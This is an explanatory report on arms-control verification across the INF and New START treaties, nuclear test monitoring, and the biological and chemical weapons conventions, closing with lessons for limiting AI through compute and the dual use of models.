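The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, after which each side had only its own intelligence to rely on. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a truck. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a truck-launched missile with a forbidden range.

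Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 km, and it put the missile's canister on display in January 2019. American officials did not attend, because viewing the canister could not establish the missile's range. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty had a commission for such disputes but no neutral judge, and neither side persuaded the other. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile of its own sixteen days later.

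The United States responded as Gan's model assumes, but not until five years after the public accusation, and the threat of that response did not make Russia give up the missile. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control, including those of INF, START and New START, had no known major failures. They detected all of the few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned missile. This record is encouraging, but it leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. The INF case also shows that a treaty can collapse even when verification works.

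Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States could still count silos and submarines from space, much as it had in 1972, but could no longer inspect missiles to count their warheads.

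New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, called the treaty a "bad deal" and demanded a new one that would include China. China, which has just over 600 warheads, refused to join. American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two sides also agreed that new talks should begin quickly, but the talks have not begun.

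An expiry date makes a treaty fragile because one unwilling government can end it by doing nothing. But governments also want a way out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The terms mostly cover a single member that wants to leave early. Finke notes that a fixed end date is easy to agree on and verify, but that a party that expects no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race.

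### The three-power statement of November 2026

No binding limit has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Their joint statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no limits and listed no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Most of the statement concerned other matters, including oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

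Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985. The INF Treaty followed two years later, so a vague statement can lead to a treaty. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated the same sentence in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The five have also held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010, but Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

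There are small signs of progress. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat that condition before the summit. Trump said that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned other countries before missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could promise to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, the old New START ceiling. This would barely constrain China, which would be unlikely to exceed the limit even if it loaded every launcher it has.

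For now, the United States and Russia still use some of the channels they set up in the Cold War, including launch notifications and crisis centres staffed around the clock. These channels reduce the risk of accidental war, but neither country has to let anyone count its warheads.

### How sensors detect a nuclear test

Test bans are easier to check from a distance, because the tremors from a nuclear explosion reach other continents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space in 1963, and tests moved underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 was meant to end those as well. Its monitoring network has 337 facilities around the world, including laboratories, and uses four kinds of sensor.

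Monitors rely mainly on seismometers to detect underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so it produces strong compression waves and relatively weak surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes the surface waves stronger. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, and they locate the event from the times at which the waves reached each station. Depth can also rule out an explosion, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

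Underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, where sound can cross an entire ocean. Other stations detect infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, from explosions in the air. A large enough conventional explosion also makes waves that these instruments pick up, so proof that a blast was nuclear has to come from stations that filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. Xenon is especially useful because it hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres. But the most useful form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and a well-sealed test may release almost no xenon.

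North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the network's seismometers detected all of them, including the first, in October 2006, when the network was still incomplete. That explosion was smaller than one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and registered at magnitude 4.1. The latest, in September 2017, reached 6.1. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the waves in 2017 were about 100 times the size of those in 2006. The radioactive evidence was much patchier. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the first test, and xenon turned up in Japan 55 days after the third, in 2013. For most of the others, the network found no gas that it could firmly trace to the test site. That hardly mattered because North Korea announced its tests, but such evidence would matter a great deal if a government denied testing.

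### The trouble with measuring size

Detecting an explosion is easier than measuring its size. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty then stalled for years in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* American estimates had put some Soviet tests above the limit. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a legal Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit if its size was estimated using Nevada data.

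The two governments settled the matter in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. They ran cables down holes next to the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed them, which gave a direct measurement to compare with readings from distant seismometers. The 1974 treaty finally took effect in 1990. As with the factory at Votkinsk, each government let its main rival into one of its most secret sites because it wanted the agreement to work.

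A country that wants to hide a nuclear test can make it look smaller by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, where the air absorbs some of the shock before it reaches the rock. Scientists first proposed this technique, called decoupling, in 1959. The United States tried it in 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome, using a hole left by an earlier nuclear test, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than that of an ordinary buried explosion. Decoupling is difficult for large explosions because they need an enormous chamber. It may be unnecessary for very small ones, since their signals are already hard to tell from those of mine blasts and minor earthquakes.

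### A ban that governments mostly observe

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has 188 signatories but is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up for everyone. All 44 had nuclear reactors when the negotiators drew up the list. Nine of the required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, no country can use the right it provides to inspect a suspicious site.

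Even so, India and Pakistan stopped testing in 1998, and North Korea is the only country that has openly tested since. Other countries have held back without any threat of legal punishment, partly because the established powers had little need for more tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 before it stopped in 1992, and it now checks its warheads with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. A country that broke the moratorium would also give its rivals an excuse to follow.

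China gave up more than the others, since it had carried out only 45 tests. Rombach (2026) argues in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that this gives China a strong incentive to gather more data as it modernises its arsenal. He also thinks the United States would be foolish to respond to Chinese cheating by openly testing again, because China and Russia would gain more from the end of the moratorium.

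### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under-secretary for arms control, told a UN disarmament meeting that China was also preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). American officials later put the yield of the 2020 explosion at 10 tons.

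His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the evidence later that month. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event 720 km away at Lop Nor, China's test site. Yeaw said it looked like a single explosion, did not fit an earthquake or mine blasting, and was small because China had used decoupling. The station is part of the CTBT monitoring organisation's network. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the recording showed two very small events 12 seconds apart and that nobody could confidently identify the cause from this data alone. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for new American tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

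Both Yeaw and Floyd could be right. Floyd said the network can detect events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, which is 50 times the alleged size. The waves were also more than 20 times smaller than those from North Korea's first test. The United States may have unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence does not settle the question. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that the years since 2020 and the lack of on-site inspections make the dispute hard to resolve in either side's favour.

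A related weakness is that the CTBT bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed during the negotiations that the limit was zero, so even a tiny explosion is illegal if it involves a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experiments that stop just short of such a reaction are legal. That line is technically difficult to draw in practice, as CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* explains, and a seismometer on another continent cannot show which side of it an experiment was on.

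The CTBT therefore bans all tests above zero yield, but monitors can reliably detect only those of hundreds of tons and up, so the ban is firm only above that size. It can still be useful. A secret 10-ton test might help an experienced laboratory check its computer models, but it would not prove that a new hydrogen bomb works, and North Korea could not have hidden its larger tests. But the political damage from a suspected small test can be much greater than the military gain, because an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove is enough to make the other side doubt the whole agreement. Since 2019, the United States has stated in its compliance reports that it suspects China and Russia of secret tests. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* reports that Trump has ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In October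 2026 the American mission to the UN called the CTBT "an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

Better sensors could narrow the gap. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off ordinary explosives underground on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. But the surest way to detect a very small explosion is to put instruments close to it, which requires the host's consent. France, Britain and the United States proposed talks in May on detecting tests of any size. American and Chinese officials have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that one source told CNN the Chinese had raised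 the idea, but senior Chinese officials denied proposing it. The experiments of 1988 show that such visits can settle this sort of argument if both governments want them to.

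## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). Eight countries, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, are not parties.

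### A ban judged by purpose

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents for hostile purposes. The convention doesn't list forbidden germs or set maximum quantities. Its wording therefore covers agents that nobody could have made in 1972, but the same flask can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what the owner intends to do with it.

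Intentions are hard to inspect. A team developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax and expose animals to it, and so does a team developing an anthrax weapon. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* acknowledges that vaccine research can lead to very similar work on weapons.

Keeping count of material doesn't help much either. The IAEA can check whether uranium is missing because uranium does not multiply. A bacterium that divides every half-hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if its food never ran out. A state could therefore keep one legal vial, destroy everything else and rebuild its stock later.

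A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but only Russia has ever done so. In November 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1973 it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts its staff at more than 50,000. The programme produced anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus in huge quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

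The programme nearly came to light in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military plant there, Compound 19, had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths. The wind was blowing away from most of the city. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that the deaths could otherwise have reached the hundreds of thousands.

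Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The United States suspected an accident at the plant and said so in 1980, but could not prove it. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons, found it plausible.

Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate on site in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) shows where the victims were when the spores escaped. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant to the edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden showed that victims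 had breathed in the spores. All this evidence had existed since 1979, but outsiders needed the government's permission to collect it.

Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the American and British governments to press Gorbachev for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and far more fermentation capacity than vaccine research needed. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors could still recognise weapons work, largely because a defector had told them where to look.

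President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. American and British teams went to several civilian plants in Russia, and Russian teams went to plants in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But Russia would not open its military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. By most accounts, Pfizer's experience helped turn American drug companies against routine inspections. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

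Deterrence in Gan's model depends on the threat of a renewed arms race. But the United States did not resume making biological weapons, even after it publicly accused the Soviet Union. It had little reason to, since it already had nuclear weapons. The threat meant to deter Soviet cheating was therefore empty, so detection alone might not have stopped Biopreparat.

### Iraq and the missing growth media

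UN inspectors had much more power in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the same sweeping rights they used against Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq denied ever making biological weapons. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, in 1991 without recognising what it was for, and Iraqi officials later said it made animal feed.

The breakthrough came from purchase records. Growing bacteria requires growth media, a nutrient mixture that hospitals also use to identify infections. Inspectors asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq and learned that it had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was enough for almost two centuries, although the mixture spoils within a few years. It had arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packets because the mixture does not keep once opened.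 About 17 tonnes were missing, and Iraq said it had ordered too much and that rioters had destroyed part of the stock.

Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

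This is the best evidence that intrusive inspections can expose a biological programme, since the inspectors forced the first confession before the defector spoke. But it took them four years, in a defeated country that could not legally refuse them entry. The purchase records that helped show the programme had existed could not show that it had ended, and Iraq had few records to prove its claim that it had destroyed its weapons in 1991. The American and British governments cited the unexplained growth media in their case for the 2003 invasion. American-led search teams later concluded that Iraq had destroyed the weapons.

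### The protocol that the United States rejected

Many governments concluded from Sverdlovsk and Iraq that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have created a permanent organisation to check compliance.

Each country would have had to declare its biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. Small teams would have visited randomly chosen declared sites for two days at a time, with two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much they could see. Other visits would have cleared up doubts about a declaration. The draft also allowed a version of a challenge inspection, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. These inspections could have covered undeclared sites, but they would have needed approval from a majority of the organisation's executive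 council.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted in Wasil et al.). He also said that visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The other countries could have continued without the United States but chose not to.

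Supporters of the protocol, including many European governments, replied that nobody had expected it to catch every violation. A cheating state would have had to keep its weapons work away from declared sites, so it could not have used its best laboratories and staff without risk. A false declaration would itself have been a breach, and much easier to prove than hostile intent. To protect trade secrets, inspectors already visited chemical plants under rules that let companies cover sensitive equipment. Supporters also pointed out that the United States had pushed for some of the limits on visits that it now called a weakness.

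Mahley was right that random visits would not have found a secret programme at an undeclared site, like those where Iraq had hidden its nuclear work. Finding one would have required intelligence good enough to justify an investigation. Nobody can say whether the protocol would have achieved the one-in-three chance of discovery that deters cheating in Gan's model, but without it discovery depended entirely on spies, defectors and accidents.

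That September, The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The factory made only harmless bacteria and was meant to test how easily a terrorist group could build one. The CIA had also built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called both projects defensive and therefore legal, and they may well have been right. But the United States had left both out of its annual declarations, and it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iraq.

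### What exists now

The main source of official information is the annual declarations that the parties have exchanged since 1987, which cover their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. The record is 113 declarations in a year, from about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 had arrived for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological and Toxin Weapons* (2025). Nobody is responsible for checking whether the declarations are true. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that few people analyse them and that many are not public.

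The convention's only secretariat is a support unit with four staff. The parties share its small costs. UNODA estimates that if they joined, Israel would pay about $12,000 a year and Eritrea $21. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but not a suspected programme whose weapons have not been used.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on verification. It has met since 2023 and decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Its chair hoped to finish in December 2025 but could not, and that month Russia also blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

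By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027.

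Agreement on the draft would still not bring inspections. After four years of talks, the draft would create a body to advise on science, another to help countries cooperate, and a further working group to continue discussing compliance and verification.

### The proposal for an AI verification system

President Trump surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification since 2001. In October it encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

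The government did not explain how the system would work. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes one possibility, in which AI would compare countries' declarations with publications, commercial data and other public information in many languages. It would then flag omissions and contradictions for people to follow up. This is a realistic use of AI, and a mismatch in trade data on growth media did help inspectors in Iraq. But they got those figures by asking suppliers, and they could then demand an explanation from Iraq. Without a right to see private records or visit sites, people using an AI system would struggle to settle the suspicions it raised. A government that used it would also have to trust whoever had built it and chosen its data.

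The United States held a lunchtime event on the proposal in Geneva on 15 December 2025 but submitted no working paper. Thomas DiNanno, the official who later accused China of a secret nuclear test, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, screen orders for synthetic DNA and spot outbreaks. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings, says the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

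There has been little sign of progress since then. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for an AI system. The White House has also cut its biosecurity staff from about 30 people to a handful, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

### Whether the ban achieved anything

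Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the convention is a large part of why biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. No government now says it has them or claims a right to them, whereas most nuclear-armed countries are open about their arsenals. The Soviet Union and Iraq hid their biological weapons programmes. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful militarily, since a state cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and few of its soldiers can train with it.

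But there are other explanations. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The weapons are also difficult to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which was not restrained by any norm, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and killed nobody, apparently because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

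The convention probably helped most with governments that had little interest in these weapons, because it gave them a reason not to start and some assurance that their neighbours would not either. It did not stop the governments that wanted them most. South Africa, a party since 1975, also ran a secret programme in the 1980s.

### How far AI resembles biology

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, see a worrying parallel with autonomous weapons. Developers can build them on civilian hardware, and a model made for logistics can be adapted to choose targets. More generally, an AI model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus, so a ban on "dangerous" AI could end up depending on purpose, as the BWC does. Facilities can also be small once a model exists, because running a stolen copy of the model weights takes far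 less equipment than training the model did, much as a stolen vial is enough to start a culture.

The chips and data centres needed to train a frontier model are much easier to find and count than fermenters and flasks. A limit on hardware would not require judging a developer's intentions, as long as dangerous models still needed so much of it. Chip purchases could also reveal a hidden project, as purchases of growth media did in Iraq.

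AI is also far more valuable than biological weapons were. Nixon gave up a weapon that his armed forces could do without, and the United States did not want it back even when it suspected Soviet cheating. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building a superior AI system would be much less likely to refrain from building its own.

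## The Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban with inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it in November 2025. Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they had to declare and destroy any they owned. As with the biological ban, whether a substance is prohibited depends on its owner's purpose. But the CWC also has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The negotiators gave them lists of chemicals and quantities to check.

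### How the convention reaches private companies

The three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making nerve agents.

| Category | Example | Peaceful use | Declare a plant that makes more than this in a year |
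|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none beyond research and medicine | 100 g |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, one step from mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne (less for the most toxic chemicals) |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Almost everything | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

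Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW every year. This works only if national law requires them to report. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) counts 131 members with comprehensive legislation and 62 with partial laws or none.

The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. Its inspectors get a briefing of up to three hours, tour the site, question staff and compare the company's records with its declaration. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to account for every kilogram of material. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) likens the method to risk assessment backed by spot checks.

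Inspectors visit only a small share of declared plants each year. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and aims for 241 a year from 2027. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* reports that members had already declared 5,225 plants in the unlisted category alone by November 2006. If inspectors made all 241 visits to such plants and picked them at random, each plant would have a 4.6% chance of a visit in any year. Even if every visit exposed every violation, the chance of discovery would take more than eight years to reach 32%, the level that deters cheating in Gan's model. Inspectors pay more attention to plants that handle the riskier listed chemicals. But Tucker reports that 10–15% of the unlisted plants had equipment flexible enough to make warfare agents or their ingredients, while most Schedule 2 plants did not.

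### Managed access

American drug companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they feared losing trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this concern through managed access, rules on what a host country may hide and what it must do for the inspectors in return.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the most detailed rules, which cover short-notice inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. It might, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

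Chemical samples need special treatment because a full analysis could reveal how a company makes its product. The inspectors' instrument separates a sample into its compounds and records a pattern for each. In "blinded" mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of about 2,000 known ones and shows inspectors only the listed chemicals and what they break down into. Tucker found that the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential data without a significant leak. But he also noted that a government trying to cheat has good reason to make an unlisted poison, which the blinded software will not report.

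Some governments wanted even more protection. The US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample may leave American territory, and India adopted a similar rule. These rules prevent independent laboratories abroad from settling a disputed result.

American chemical companies nevertheless lobbied for the convention, partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. This gave them a commercial reason, which the drug companies lacked, to accept inspectors.

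### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared chemical weapons and have destroyed all the weapons they declared, under the OPCW's supervision. The total was 72,304 tonnes, according to Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment. Inspectors stayed at each destruction plant while it was running. In 2005 this took 15,519 inspector-days, almost six times as many as the OPCW spent inspecting industry.

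The destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles was late and expensive. The convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed an extension to April 2012 at most, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The US Army had planned to burn its weapons, but people living near some of the depots objected, and Congress made the Army develop other methods. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion, compared with a mid-1980s estimate of less than $2 billion.

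The OPCW's members saw the second missed deadline coming and spent more than a year negotiating a response. They required Russia and the United States to set new completion dates, report regularly and receive visits from other members, but imposed no penalty. Trapp notes that the decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. This mild approach worked because both countries were slow rather than dishonest, and sanctions would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants.

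The convention deserves only part of the credit for the destruction of the two largest stockpiles, which belonged to the United States and Russia. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep cuts. The convention's effect on countries with smaller stockpiles is easier to see. India had denied having chemical weapons until it joined the convention and declared more than 1,000 tonnes.

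### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal in which President Bashar al-Assad's government would give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated the declared weapons in about a year.

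Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, and OPCW specialists found gaps in Syria's declaration, which Syria never explained. In April 2017 a government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW matched impurities in that sarin to an ingredient that Syria had surrendered for destruction, and they blamed the Syrian government. Russia then used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of their mandate.

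No country has a veto at the OPCW, so other governments took the question there. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers. Its new attribution team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including a chlorine attack that killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Assad's government never let the team into the country. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country, according to AP (2026). The suspension mattered little to a government that was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection, and it did not correct its declaration.

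Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors, who now suspect about 100 sites besides the 26 that Assad declared. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that these included rockets of the type used at Ghouta and bombs matching those dropped on Khan Shaykhun. Russia's delegate at the UN questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

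Syria regained its vote at the OPCW in July 2026. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what is probably production or weapons equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The full inventory may never be known. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, told Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he does not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because of Israeli air strikes.

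For a decade, inspectors could show that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false, but they could not find the hidden weapons until Assad's government fell. Still, the convention removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during its civil war, and Assad's forces would otherwise have had far more to use.

### Novichok and the war in Ukraine

The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

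The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists invented in the 1970s and 1980s. Most were not on the convention's schedules, although governments had known about them since the 1990s. Tucker explained more than a decade before the attack that they were left off because Russia would not admit to having developed them and several Western countries feared that listing them would show others how to make them. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2020, in the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related chemical that was still not on the schedules.

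Most of the accusations in Ukraine concern tear gas, which the convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Russia accuses Ukraine in turn. OPCW laboratories have since found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil from the front, according to three reports up to June 2025. The OPCW did not identify who used the gas, because Ukraine had asked it only to identify the chemical. Inspectors also cannot check whether an army is diverting police supplies, because members do not have to open their tear gas stocks to routine inspection.

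### The inspection nobody has requested

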